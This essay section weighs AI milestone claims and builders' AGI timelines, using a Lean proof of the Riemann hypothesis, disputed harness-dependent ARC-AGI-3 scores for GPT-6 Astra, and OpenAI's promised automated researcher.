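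### Milestones with a test, and AGI

Some AI milestones have good tests. Zvi reported in November 2026 that Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Their proof was in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Anthropic later used Claude to shorten it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. If someone had promised this proof by a given date, people could have agreed on whether the deadline was met.

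Results on a numerical benchmark are easier to dispute. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve, and a model has to work out the rules. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, published two scores, each obtained with a different harness (the software that connects a model to the puzzles). Astra got 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own methods for managing the model's memory. OpenAI declared that Astra "saturates" the benchmark, and The Next Web responded with the headline *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

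The lower score is better for comparing models, because every company's model is tested with the same software. The higher score is closer to what a customer could achieve with everything OpenAI provides. A promise of "90% on ARC-AGI-3 by September 2026" would have been kept or broken depending on which score was used. The best score in March was below 1%, so progress was very fast by either measure.

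Even a perfect score would not have settled whether Astra was AGI, because the benchmark covers only one of the many abilities AGI would need. The foundation said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI, and the AI critic Gary Marcus disputed that it was. Altman had already stopped using AGI as a target. Asked in October 2025 when it would arrive, he called the term "hugely overloaded" and gave the date for an automated researcher instead, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* (2025).

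### Should anyone trust the builders' dates for AGI?

The best reason to trust AI builders' timelines is that builders can see progress the public cannot. METR found that Anthropic had finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026. A year before their first flight, the Wright brothers also knew of progress that the public could not see. METR also saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks to further progress. Even forecasters with no product to sell have moved towards the builders' timelines. Members of the AI Futures Project now give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028, assuming that nobody deliberately slows it down much.

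However, inside knowledge helps most with results that are nearly finished. Intel knew more than anyone about its transistors when it promised 20 GHz, yet it never reached that speed. AGI would need a kind of judgement at which models are still weak in METR's tests, and companies cannot easily train models for it because nobody can quickly check the answers. A builder's private information about next year's model may be of little use in predicting how long that weakness will take to fix.

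AI companies also have strong financial reasons to give early dates, and they can choose what AGI means when a date arrives. Some of their predictions are so vague that almost any outcome would fit them. In December 2026, for example, Altman predicted that what people expect of AI will have "totally changed" by the end of 2027, according to Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026).

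On balance, the builders' dates are good evidence that AGI could come within a few years, but poor evidence for any particular year. OpenAI's March 2028 date for an AI researcher deserves more attention than any date for AGI because OpenAI could still make it testable. Altman said in 2025 that the company would "define what that means", but its September 2026 post described the researcher only as a system that could further progress in AI and AI safety under human supervision. If OpenAI published a list of research projects that the system must complete and let outsiders judge the results, people could check in 2028 whether it had met the date.
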